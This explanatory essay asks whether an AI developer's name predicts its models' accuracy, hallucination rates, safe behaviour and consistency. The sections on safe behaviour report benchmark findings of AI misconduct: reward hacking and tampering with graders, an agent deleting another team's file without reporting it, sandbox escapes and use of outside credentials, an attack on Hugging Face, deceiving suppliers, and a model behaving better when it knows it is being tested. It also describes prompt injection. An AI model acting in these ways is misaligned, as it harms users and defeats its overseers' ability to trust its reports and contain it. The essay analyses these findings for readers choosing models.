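| | November 2025 | In between | October and November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 48% (Claude 4.1 Opus) | | 50% (Claude Opus 5.5) |
| OpenAI | 81% (GPT-5) | 92% (GPT-5.6 Sol), then 51% (GPT-6 Astra) | 59% (GPT-6.2 Astra) |
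| Google | 88% (Gemini 3 Pro) | 50% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 4% (Gemini 4 Argon), 11% (Gemini 4 Carbon) |

Last year's ranking would have predicted this year's poorly. Anthropic still does better than OpenAI, but Google has gone from last to first, so two of the three pairwise comparisons have reversed. Last year's rates, used as forecasts, would have been almost exactly right for Anthropic, 22 points too high for OpenAI and at least 77 points too high for Google. This shows that rankings can reverse within a year, though three developers are too few to show how often they do.

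xAI's record points the same way. Its Grok 4 had a rate of 64% in November 2025, and by spring 2026 its Grok 4.20 had the lowest on the board, at 17%, according to Artificial Analysis. In twelve months the lowest rate passed from Anthropic to xAI and then to Google.

Artificial Analysis changed the test's contents in October 2026 (version 1.1) to remove questions that had become too easy, so small differences between the first and last columns mean little. But this change can't explain most of the movement. The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* reported that Google's rate fell by 38 points from one model to the next while the old questions were still in use. OpenAI's rate fell by 41 points in a single release in September, while accuracy rose by 4 points.

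These jumps may occur partly because guessing is in part a habit that training instils. Jackson and colleagues point out that most tests give credit for a lucky guess and no credit for an honest refusal, which encourages developers to train models that always answer. A developer that decides to reward refusals instead may be able to change the habit in a single release, even though its data, equipment and expertise carry over from earlier models.

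The lead in accuracy also passed from one developer to another. xAI's Grok 4 was first in the launch results, published in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025). Google's Gemini 3 Pro then beat it by 14 points, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. By spring OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was ahead with 57%, and around the start of November Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 led with 68%. But all four developers were already well known, so someone who assumed that the most accurate model would come from a famous laboratory would have been right every time.

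A developer's reputation is a less reliable cue to how often its model guesses. Command A+, from the much less famous developer Cohere, has the third-lowest hallucination rate on the current leaderboard, at 14%. A buyer who ruled out every unfamiliar name would have missed it, although she would also need to check how much the model knows.

### Large and small models under one name

The same company sold Claude 4.1 Opus and Claude 4.5 Haiku at the same time, but Opus, the larger and more expensive model, answered more than twice as many questions correctly. It also guessed nearly twice as often when it lacked the answer. Claims that "Claude" was knowledgeable and that it rarely made things up could therefore both have been right, the first about Opus and the second about Haiku.

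Models from the same company can differ more in general ability than the best models from the leading companies do. On the current Intelligence Index, Claude Opus 5.5 scores 59 and Claude Haiku 5.5 scores 36, while the best models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all score above 60, within a few points of each other. Meta's small model Muse Ember also scores 36, at a third of Haiku's cost per task, so a buyer looking for a cheap model would gain nothing on this measure by paying extra for Anthropic's name.

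Size doesn't always matter much. On Ho and colleagues' scale, OpenAI's o4-mini was only 0.04 units below the larger o3, which is about a month of progress at the frontier. OpenAI's earlier small model, o3-mini, was level with o1, an older large one. Google's models show that size can make a difference, but also that a newer small model can beat an older large one. In September, Artificial Analysis put Argon 12 points above Gemini 3.8 Flash, Google's small model, and put Flash 11 points above Gemini 3.1 Pro, the large model Google had released earlier in the year.

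A smaller model doesn't always guess much less than a larger one from the same developer. GPT-6.2 Sol costs a quarter as much per word as GPT-6.2 Astra, but its hallucination rate is 55%, close to Astra's 59%. So the tenant can't assume that the difference between Anthropic's large and small models also holds for OpenAI's. She would have to look up the exact model, which she can't do if the app shows only the developer's name.

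## Does the name predict safe behaviour?

An accurate model can still behave badly. Suppose the tenant asks an assistant to translate all 40 clauses of her lease and then check each one against the Finnish, but it skips the checking and tells her it has finished. This is reward hacking, passing a task's check by a shortcut that defeats the task's purpose. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) lists other shortcuts that AI agents take when they use tools to do a task, such as guessing an answer from stray information near the task or tampering with the code that grades the work. The tenant would be unlikely to notice any of these, so she has to depend on people who test for them.

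### Twenty models and 25 chances to cheat

The largest public comparison of this kind is Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which opened on December 1, 2026. It covers 17 benchmarks and has reports on 78 models. Gray Swan, a security startup founded by computer scientists from Carnegie Mellon University, keeps its test items private so that they don't end up in training data.

*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a reward-hacking benchmark that gives 20 models ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios and scores each model by the share of runs in which it cheated. In one run, an agent had to free up space in a storage area that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

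| Developer | Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Google | Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Google | Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Google | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |
| xAI | Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |

Among these models, the developer's name looks like an excellent cue. Both OpenAI models cheated less than both Anthropic models, which cheated less than all three from Google.

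The developer share of variance gives less support for using the name as a predictor. It is about 43% for the seven models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, not much higher than the 33% average expected if the three names were shuffled randomly among those models. Grok is excluded because a developer with only one model always looks perfectly consistent.

But if the same sum uses the logarithms of the rates, the share is about 84%.

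The two figures differ mainly because of Gemini 3.8 Flash. On the percentage scale, Flash is so far from the other models that it contributes 79% of the total variation. It is 33 points above Google's average, so much of that variation counts as a difference within Google. Without Flash, the developer share would be about 75%.

On a logarithmic scale, going from 1% to 10% counts as much as going from 10% to 100%. OpenAI's two models cheated in about 1% of runs, Anthropic's in about 4%, and Google's in anywhere from about 8% to nearly two-thirds. Google's rates varied eightfold, but a typical Google model still cheated about 22 times as often as a typical OpenAI one.

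Both figures are correct, but they suit different questions. The logarithms are better for comparing whose models cheat more, and for that question the buyer can learn a lot from the developer's name. If she wants to know how many of 100 jobs she will have to redo, she needs the percentages. Knowing only that the model is Google's, she would expect about 30 bad jobs, when the real number could be 8 or 63.

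The logarithmic result is also less likely to be luck. There are 105 ways to sort seven models into groups of two, two and three. Nineteen of them would give a larger share than the real grouping by developer with percentages, but only one would with logarithms.

These seven are the models highlighted on Gray Swan's front page and in the press coverage, a selection that favours new releases and extreme scores, so they aren't a random sample. Faisal also gives the rate for an older Anthropic model, Claude Opus 5, which cheated more than Google's Neon, at 14.1%. Adding it lowers the developer share to 41% on percentages and 78% on logarithms, against 29% for random labels. Developers' rates therefore overlap, but the broad pattern holds across the full table. OpenAI and Anthropic models have the seven lowest rates, and the four open-weight models, which anyone can download, scored between 16.6%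 and 44.1%.

Small gaps in the table mean little. The confidence interval for Opus 5.5, for example, runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, nearly reaching GPT-6.2 Sol at one end and Neon at the other.

Gray Swan also has a commercial interest in some of the companies it ranks. A 2024 item on its *Latest News* page mentions its work for companies like OpenAI and Anthropic, the two that did best on cheating. *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship*, also from Gray Swan, advertises private testing to developers. According to Faisal, the firm pays for its public evaluations itself under a written conflict-of-interest policy. It is mildly reassuring that an Nvidia model did worst of all on one of the tracker's other tests, even though Gray Swan and Nvidia are developing 12 benchmarks together.

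### The order changes with the test

That other test measures prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model has to read. The tenant's lease, for example, could contain invisible text telling her assistant to send her bank details to a stranger. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report, reports that Google's models did best. Over 15 different attacks, the chance of at least one success was 2.3% against Gemini 4 Argon and 2.5% against Gemini 4 Carbon, with the Claude models close behind. It was 64.7% against Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, and 94.3% against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

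The two models that were hardest to hijack were both Google's, so a buyer who judged Google's models unsafe from their cheating scores would have avoided them.

On two more of the tracker's tests, OpenAI is ahead of Google again. Gray Swan tries to trick models into helping with chemical or biological weapons, and measures how often a single attempt works:

| | Chemical | Biological |
|---|---|---|
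| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

OpenAI's lead is much smaller here than on reward hacking, where Neon cheated ten times as often as Astra.

The order of OpenAI and Anthropic isn't stable either. The AI Security Institute, a research body inside the British government, ran five of their models through hacking exercises in which the model has to find a hidden string of text without breaking set rules. It counted any banned or out-of-scope shortcut as cheating. All five models cheated, as Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reported in July. Some searched the web for answers and others got around the limits of the sandbox, the closed-off computer environment they were supposed to stay in. Each model had 475 runs:

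| Developer | Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Anthropic | Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

This time Anthropic did better. Its models cheated in 8.5% of runs on average, compared with 12.7% for OpenAI's, so a buyer should expect cheating in roughly one run in ten from either. The developer share of the difference is about 83%, compared with an average of 25% for random labels, but the difference itself is small. When the institute later asked the models about what they had done, they said it was wrong less than half the time.

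These models were older than the ones on Gray Swan's list and the tasks were different, so OpenAI may have improved more since then, or Anthropic's models may behave better in hacking exercises. We can't tell which from these two sets of results.

Cheating on such exercises is common well beyond these two companies. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 leading models on 23 security tasks, and all but one cheated when the instructions did not forbid it. Of all the passes, 37.1% involved cheating. Kouremetis then told the models to solve the tasks legitimately, and in the harshest version listed the banned behaviours and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. The overall cheating rate fell from 33.0% to 8.5%. Changing the instructions therefore reduced cheating about fourfold, while the gap between OpenAI and Anthropic in the British test was only one and a half times. But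 eight models still cheated under the harshest wording, and four models cheated more when given a warning.

A large gap between systems on one test may not carry over to another. Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1% of Gray Swan's runs and Grok 4.7 in 50.9%. In Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), both models and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol had a simulated year to make as much money as possible from a vending machine, and all three deceived their suppliers. Opus invented price histories and misled suppliers about terms they had already agreed, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for, and Grok adopted a written policy of hiding duplicate shipments. This doesn't show that the three were equally dishonest, but someone who chose Opus for its low cheating rate would still have had an agent that lied to suppliers.

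Some of this disagreement comes from the tests themselves. Judging whether an answer is harmful is less mechanical than marking a multiple-choice exam, and another AI model often does it. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, collected six models' answers to 400 harmful requests and had one AI judge mark the same answers 12 times, with the instructions worded differently each time. Depending on the wording, the judge marked between 13.3% and 37.5% of DeepSeek V3's answers as harmful, and between 4.8% and 21.9% of those from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6.

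DeepSeek V3 came last under every wording, and MiniMax M2 came first or joint first, but models in the middle changed order. So a buyer can put some trust in a gap as wide as the one between GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash, but much less in a gap of four points.

A developer's fame was a poor guide to safe behaviour in Zhang's comparison. Averaged over the 12 wordings, Claude Sonnet gave harmful answers to about 14% of requests and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to about 4%. Two models from less famous Chinese developers had lower rates than Claude Sonnet, with Kimi K2.5 at about 10% and MiniMax M2 at under 2%. Most of the sensitivity to wording came from requests about copyright, where people could reasonably disagree about what counts as harm. The judge counted an answer as harmful only if it gave specific, usable information, so a model could have scored well partly by being vague.

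Safety also covers many different things. In *Policy-Grounded Safety Evaluation of 20 Large Language Models*, Contreras (2026) tested 20 commercial models in ten areas, using a tool made by Contreras's company. The models' overall safety scores ranged from 52.4% to 86.2%. The average scores for each area ranged much more widely, from 24.3% on privacy and impersonation to 95.7% on misinformation. A user worried about privacy would have learned more from how models in general handle it than from how much the best and worst models differ overall.

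### When the next model behaves differently

A developer's record on safety can go out of date as quickly as its record on guessing. In November 2026, Help Net Security reported on Anthropic's tests of its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox. Claude Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, and its successor, Mythos 5.2, did so in 3.1%. Anyone who judged the new model by the old one would have overestimated the rate about 12-fold. This change was an improvement, but a user who sees only the name "Claude Mythos" can't rule out that a new version behaves worse than the last.

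There is also a reason to be careful with improvements like this. A model that recognises a test may behave better during it than it would at work. In peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, a pseudonymous researcher put two Anthropic models in an environment built to tempt them into a shortcut, with and without a line saying that it was part of a benchmark:

| | Without the line | With the line |
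|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

The newer model cheated less in both cases, so some of the improvement may be real. But the line about testing made hardly any difference to the old model's cheating rate and cut the new one's by four-fifths. If Fable 5.2 often detects that it is in a test without being told, its published scores will overstate how well it behaves elsewhere, and a developer's name could predict test results well but everyday conduct much less well. The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it "very tentative".

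On another benchmark still in development, peralice found that Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs and Opus 5.5 in about 30%. Gray Swan's figure for both was 4.1%.

### Rating the company instead of the model

Some organisations rate what companies do about safety instead of how their models behave. The best known of these ratings is the AI Safety Index from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. Its reviewers consider things like a company's published safety plans, its governance and how much it tells outsiders. In the December 2025 edition, they gave Anthropic and OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C and xAI a D.

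That order roughly matches Gray Swan's cheating scores a year later. OpenAI and Anthropic lead on both, with Google behind them, and xAI's only model in the table above cheated in half its runs. Careful companies may well train better-behaved models. But four companies is a small sample, and the order was different for prompt injection, where Google ranked first. The index also includes some test results, so it isn't fully independent of how models behave.

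The tenant can learn things from a rating of practices that no test of a finished model could show, such as whether the company has a plan for what to do if it discovers a serious problem. But the rating can't help her choose between Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 3.8 Flash, because they come from the same company and share its grade, even though one cheated eight times as often as the other.

### Developers that report their own failures

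Most people probably learn about AI safety from news of incidents, and OpenAI had several in the summer of 2026. In July its agents escaped from a sandbox during a security test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Faisal writes that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages as they looked for ways to fool the test's automatic scorer. Constantin (2026) reported in *More AI agents escaped their tests, OpenAI and UK reveal* that OpenAI disclosed two more cases of models escaping tests in August. Four months later, OpenAI's newest models had the lowest cheating rates on Gray Swan's list.

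They were newer models, and OpenAI may have fixed what went wrong. But even without any improvement, a count of news stories would be a poor measure of how a developer's models behave, because it depends on three things:

reported incidents = actual incidents × share noticed × share disclosed

Suppose one laboratory has 20 incidents in a year, notices 10 of them and publishes all 10. Another has 60, notices 6 and publishes 2. Judged by published incidents, the second laboratory looks five times safer, although it had three times as many incidents.

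Outside testing can distort the picture in a similar way. The British institute's July results covered only models from OpenAI and Anthropic. In August, Stokel-Walker's *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* described another British evaluation, in which agents running on those two companies' models took unauthorised actions online. Readers of both stories would have had two more reasons to distrust OpenAI and Anthropic, but no information about how a Google or xAI model would have done.

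If users punish every disclosure, they also give developers a reason to keep quiet. Suppose a laboratory's reputation is worth 100 million, and it would lose all of that if an incident became public. If there is a one-in-five chance that someone else will reveal the incident, silence costs the laboratory 20 million on average. Disclosing it voluntarily costs less only if users forgive more than four-fifths of the damage when a company comes forward. A tenant who wants honest developers should therefore treat a voluntary report more leniently than a leak.

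She can't always tell which of the two she is looking at. Hugging Face disclosed the July attack on the 16th, and OpenAI confirmed its part on the 21st. OpenAI's confirmation is therefore weaker evidence of openness than a report of something nobody else had discovered.

### Marking one's own work

Most public data on the safety of AI models comes from the developers' own evaluations, as InternetUA notes. Developers can test a model before release and watch thousands of their own staff use it, so they often know more than any outsider. They also choose what to measure and what to publish.

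Kouremetis gives an example of a developer apparently not checking for cheating. Anthropic's published documentation for Claude Opus 4.6 described a set of hacking exercises called Cybench as "saturated", with pass rates near 100%, but did not include an audit for cheating. In Kouremetis's own audit, the average pass rate fell from 41.5% to 26.1% when he left out passes that involved cheating. A reader who took an unaudited pass rate at face value could be misled about both how capable a model is and how honestly it works.

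Independent measurement is growing. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, the research organisation FAR.AI presents a public ranking meant to replace developers' claims about their safeguards with a measure that anyone can check. Outsiders can also review a developer's own evidence if the developer shares it.

In October 2026, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had concluded that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of causing catastrophic harm by pursuing aims it did not intend. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but it attributed the low risk mainly to the models' limited capabilities and less to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and doubted that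 Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

METR had also seen examples that the public version of the report left out, and these led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who judged Anthropic by the published report alone would probably have overrated its monitoring.

METR's reason for agreeing matters more than its agreement to whether Anthropic's name predicts safe behaviour. A developer can carry good safeguards and training methods over from one model to the next, as it does its data and expertise, but not limited capability, because the next model is built to be more capable. If METR is right, Anthropic's record up to July 2026 is only weak evidence that a much more capable Claude would be safe.

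## Does a good name carry over from one task to another?

A developer's record may not carry over from one model to the next, or from one task to another. AI laboratories earn much of their reputation from computer code, mathematics and exam questions. The tenant needs to know how well success at coding predicts success at translating leases.

### One factor behind most scores

Models that do well on one test usually do well on others. The psychologist Charles Spearman noticed the same pattern in people's test results in 1904 and explained it with a single quantity, general intelligence. A general factor summarises the pattern with one number per model, which accounts for as much as possible of the model's scores on every test. There may be no single mechanism behind it.

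Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, looked for a general factor in the results of 96 leading model configurations (each a model at one effort setting) on 12 benchmarks. Zhu rescaled the benchmarks so that each contributed equally to the total variation, and a single weighted sum of the scores accounted for 79% of that total. In people, the equivalent share is typically 40 to 60%, according to Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, also found one general factor, in the scores of 156 models on 10 benchmarks.

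A model that scores well on one kind of task tends to score well on others, which helps a buyer who relies on reputation. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* gives a median rank correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different ones. If scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.68 means that a model that beats another at, say, coding will also beat it on a test from another category about three times in four. Within a category, the rate is only slightly higher, at about four times in five.

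A single model can also lead in many professions at once. Claude Fable 5 came first in all six of Artificial Analysis's indices for finance, law, medicine, strategy, engineering and economics, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 dominates new industry benchmarks at a steep premium*. Someone who trusted Anthropic for legal work because of its coding models would have picked the model that ranked first in law.

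But about half of the variation in Zhu's general factor is associated with release date, because newer models tend to be better at everything. The tenant is choosing between two models on sale today, so most of that half doesn't help her. When Zhu removed the effect of date, the factor's share of the variation that the benchmarks have in common fell from 75% to 60%. The size of that fall is very uncertain, with a plausible range from a small rise to a drop of 33 points.

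Krakauer suggests that models are becoming more specialised. On four older benchmarks, the main component's share fell from 92% among models released between March 2023 and March 2024 to 64% among those released after September 2024, when reasoning models arrived. But the last group contains only four models, and Zhu's much larger sample from July 2026 still has a strong general factor.

### Better at both tasks and wrong half the time

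The general factor ranks models against each other. The tenant also needs to know how often the model she picks will be right, and for that the difficulty of her task matters as much as the quality of the model. The formula behind the capability scale of Ho and colleagues includes both:

score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty))

The function σ turns any number into a score between 0% and 100%. A model whose capability equals the task's difficulty scores 50%. The slope is how sharply scores rise as capability increases.

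Suppose the famous laboratory's model has a capability of 3 and the unknown firm's has 2. Translating an ordinary email has a difficulty of 0, translating a Finnish lease has a difficulty of 3, and both tasks have a slope of 1.

| | Ordinary email | Finnish lease |
|---|---|---|
| Famous laboratory's model | 95% | 50% |
| Unknown firm's model | 88% | 27% |

The famous laboratory's model is better at both tasks and still gets half of the lease wrong. A single general factor explains all the differences between the two models here, yet the tenant couldn't use it to decide whether to sign. The maker's name gives her some evidence of the model's capability, but not of how difficult Finnish leases are.

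The value of picking the better model also depends on difficulty. If the email were easier still, with a difficulty of −2, both models would be right more than 98% of the time, so the choice would hardly matter.

### A developer's profile

Models don't rank in the same order on every task, and models from the same developer share some of the differences. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* removed the general factor from a large set of scores and examined the remaining variation. The next component had positive weights for agentic work, such as doing office jobs in a simulated company and operating a computer, and negative weights for understanding video and very hard mathematics. The five models with the highest values on this component were all Anthropic's, and the five with the lowest were all OpenAI's.

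So a developer's models can share a pattern of strengths and weaknesses as well as an overall level of capability. The component was only "borderline significant", but Ho and colleagues found a similar pattern using a different method. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on a coding benchmark than predicted from its overall capability, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on a benchmark that uses images. Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on the image benchmark, and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse than predicted on the coding benchmark.

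Part of Anthropic's profile has lasted into 2026. Epoch AI publishes a general capability index and separate versions for mathematics and software engineering. *Domain-specific ECI* explains that a model scoring 160 in mathematics and 155 overall is as good at mathematics as one would expect of a model scoring 160 overall. In May, Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) reported that Claude models were still better at software than their general scores implied. The gap in mathematics may be closing, since the mathematics scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 were both within one point of their general scores. Neither specialised index covers video or images, so they can't show whether the weakness there remains.

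OpenAI's newer models, by contrast, tend to be stronger in mathematics than in software engineering. In September, Epoch AI gave GPT-6 Astra 166 overall, the highest score of any model, and a record 170 in mathematics. It scored 164 in software engineering and did not rank first.

A buyer who knows these profiles can do better than one who knows only which developer is ahead, but probably not by much. In Zhu's data, the second component accounted for less than 8% of the variation, no more than chance could produce. When Zhu used the other benchmarks to predict scores on benchmarks of professional work, a simple average explained 77% of the variation, and allowing for three factors raised this to 81%.

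### The jagged frontier

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* reports the best-known experiment on uneven AI ability. In 2023, Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues randomly assigned 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and some training in how to use it.

Some of the consultants did 18 realistic tasks involved in inventing and launching a new product. GPT-4 could do these tasks well, and consultants with AI completed 12.2% more of them and worked 25.1% faster than those without it. Graders also rated their work more than 40% higher. The other consultants had to recommend a strategy for a company from its financial data and interviews with its staff, a problem the researchers had designed so that GPT-4 would probably get it wrong. On this problem, consultants with AI were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer.

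The researchers called the boundary between the two sorts of task a "jagged technological frontier" because tasks that seem equally hard to a person can fall on opposite sides of it. According to *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025), AI made the consultants' work on the strategy problem look better but made their recommendations less accurate. The consultants often failed to recognise when the AI was likely to mislead them, even though the tasks were close to their daily jobs. The tenant is in a worse position to recognise this because they don't read Finnish.

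The researchers chose the strategy problem because GPT-4 was bad at it, so the 19 points don't measure how often people run into such tasks. GPT-4 is long out of date, and current models may well solve that problem, but AI performance is still uneven across tasks. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, a review published in July 2026, concludes that AI has passed human experts on many well-defined tasks, but lists reliability over long tasks and knowing when it might be wrong among the things people still do better.

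Small changes to a task can greatly change a model's score. Haznitrama and colleagues gave models the same pattern puzzles in two formats. When the models could choose from eight answers, Claude Sonnet 4 solved 56% and GPT-5 solved 54%. When they had to write the answer themselves, Claude solved 38.5% and GPT-5 solved 60.5%. In another test, GPT-5 had to search a grid of boxes for hidden tokens. It scored 0.631 out of 1 with pictures of the grid alone and 0.989 with pictures and a text description, although the description added no new information.

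Uneven reliability does the most harm when users don't know where the model is weak. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) argues that a model that is very good on average can still be hard to use productively, because users can't easily infer how reliable it will be on a given prompt. If the tenant knew her assistant was bad at notice periods, she could ask a Finnish speaker about that one clause.

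### What people infer from one good answer

People often guess where a model will succeed from a few answers they have seen. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied how people make these guesses in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* They asked people to estimate how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a question correctly, then showed them how a model had answered a different question and asked for a new estimate. They collected 18,972 such judgements on questions from 79 kinds of task.

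When the researchers paired questions at random, people usually didn't change their estimate. When they did, their inference was sometimes wrong. For example, people who saw a model correctly track players' positions in a puzzle about a football match became more confident that it would solve an almost identical one, but Llama-2 70B got the first right and the second wrong.

A more capable model can produce worse results if its abilities lead people to use it for tasks it can't do. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic, and another that can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus, which is simpler. A user who sees the second model handle multivariable calculus may reasonably assume that it can do all mathematics. If she divides her questions equally among the three subjects, it gets a third of them wrong. The weaker model makes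 no mistakes, because she uses it only for arithmetic.

To see whether this happens with real models, the researchers trained a small language model to imitate people's judgements. They measured how well those simulated expectations matched the actual answers of eight models. When right and wrong answers were weighted equally, GPT-4 scored best, at 0.569. In the most cautious setting, wrong answers counted 99 times as much as right ones. There, GPT-4 scored worst, at 0.379, and Alpaca, a far less capable model, scored best, at 0.392.

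The gap between those last two scores is tiny. With that weighting, the score is roughly people's average doubt that a model will answer correctly, measured on the questions it gets wrong. For both models, people would have put the chance of a right answer to those questions at a little over 60%. The score also adjusts for how many questions each model gets wrong, so making fewer mistakes barely improves GPT-4's score. The study gives good evidence that people fail to anticipate a capable model's errors, but much weaker evidence that they would be better off with a less capable one.

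Nobody seems to have repeated the study with models from 2025 or 2026. Related work supports the idea that people misjudge where AI will fail. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) cites experiments by Dreyfuss and Raux in which people expected questions that are hard for humans to be hard for a language model too, though the model's difficulties were different.

In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) tested whether beliefs about one AI system carry over between tasks. Their 240 participants used a simulated assistant to check grammar, plan trips and answer questions about pictures. The assistant's accuracy was fixed within each task but differed between tasks. For every 10 points higher a participant estimated the assistant's accuracy at the end of one task, her estimate at the start of the next was 3 to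 4 points higher.

If models that are good at one thing are usually good at others, a user who doesn't yet know how good her assistant is should use its grammar to help judge its travel advice. So Biswas and colleagues seem too strict in expecting a rational user to start afresh with each task. Carrying over a third of the difference could be about right, or even too cautious.

More worryingly, people changed their minds only about half as much as the evidence justified. The experiment didn't involve developers' names, but if people are equally slow to revise an expectation based on a name, the tenant would trust a famous laboratory for longer than its answers justify.

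### The halo effect

People sometimes let a good impression of one quality raise their opinion of unrelated ones. The psychologist Edward Thorndike named this the halo effect in 1920, after finding that army officers who rated a man highly for one quality tended to rate him highly for others, more consistently than Thorndike thought plausible.

With AI, some of this carry-over is justified. Suppose the famous laboratory's model beats the unknown firm's by 20 points on English contracts. If scores on English and Finnish contracts have a correlation of 0.7 and the same spread, the best guess is that it leads by 14 points on Finnish ones. A tenant who expects the full 20 expects 6 points more than the scores justify, and only that excess is a halo effect.

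The halo effect can be much larger when she judges an assistant's conduct by its ability. She might conclude that an assistant that writes beautifully will also keep her lease confidential, or will tell her when it doesn't know something. But the general factor in test scores is not evidence of confidentiality, and models that know a lot can still hallucinate often.

### Languages, laws and documents outside the benchmarks

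The correlations between benchmarks come from tasks that someone chose to turn into benchmarks. Developers know many of these tests and compete on them. Whether the correlations extend to untested tasks depends on what causes them.

Epoch AI describes two possible reasons why scores on different benchmarks rise together. One deep ability may lie behind all the scores, so that improving it makes a developer's models better at everything. Or there may be many separate abilities, which rise together because developers pay to improve each of them. Benchmark scores would look much the same in either case, but the difference matters to the tenant. A developer that had never thought about Finnish leases would still make its models better at them by improving the one deep ability, whereas if the abilities are separate, it would have to work on Finnish leases specifically and might see little profit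 in that.

Epoch AI sees slight evidence that AI abilities are separate, since Anthropic's extra work on agentic coding didn't make Claude exceptional at advanced mathematics. A test of something unusual would be more informative. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes one from July that used a complex board game. Its results suggest that AI systems struggle to learn from experience.

A model may have had little text to learn from in a rare language, and being good at English doesn't supply missing vocabulary. Someone with a document in Northern Sámi, which has perhaps 25,000 speakers, therefore has much less reason to rely on a developer's general reputation than someone with a document in Finnish, which has over five million speakers and plenty of text online.

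Local law adds a different problem, because the right answer depends on where the tenant lives. A model can do very well on an American law exam and still give her Ohio's notice period when she lives elsewhere, and she couldn't tell from the exam score that the answer was wrong.

A firm's own documents are often private, so the model's training data may not include them. General reading skill probably carries over fairly well if the firm provides the right file. Knowledge doesn't carry over, because no public benchmark could have measured whether a model correctly interprets "Tier 2", which means something different in the firm's Oslo office. The firm would learn more by using 50 of its own files to test the model than by looking at the developer's rank on any leaderboard.

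## Does the name still stand for the same model after an update?

A firm that tests a model on 50 of its own files learns how well the model worked that day, but a month later the developer may have changed the system and kept the name. Likewise, the tenant may get something quite different in the autumn from the assistant her friend recommended in the spring.

### What can change behind a fixed name

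The tenant's translation could get better or worse because of a change in any of these:

| What changes | How it could affect her lease |
|---|---|
| Weights, the numbers a model learns in training | Further training makes the translation more fluent but less exact |
| System prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's message | An instruction to be brief makes the model summarise clauses |
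| Safety filters, which block some requests and answers | A stricter filter blocks a clause about eviction |
| Retrieval, which finds documents for the model to read | The assistant stops looking up Finnish tenancy law |
| Routing, which picks the model that answers | Her request goes to a smaller, cheaper model |
| Reasoning effort, how long the model works before it answers | The model no longer checks its own translation |
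| Numerical precision, how exactly the computer stores the weights | Rounding saves money but alters a few answers |

*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) calls such a change a silent update if it affects what users experience and the developer doesn't publicly tie it to a named version and a date.

Even a one-sentence change to a system prompt can affect how well a model performs. In April 2026, Anthropic added a line to the system prompt of Claude Code, its programming tool, telling the model to keep final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more. Anthropic had found no harm in weeks of internal testing. According to its *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, a broader set of tests later showed a 3% drop on one evaluation, and the company removed the line after four days.

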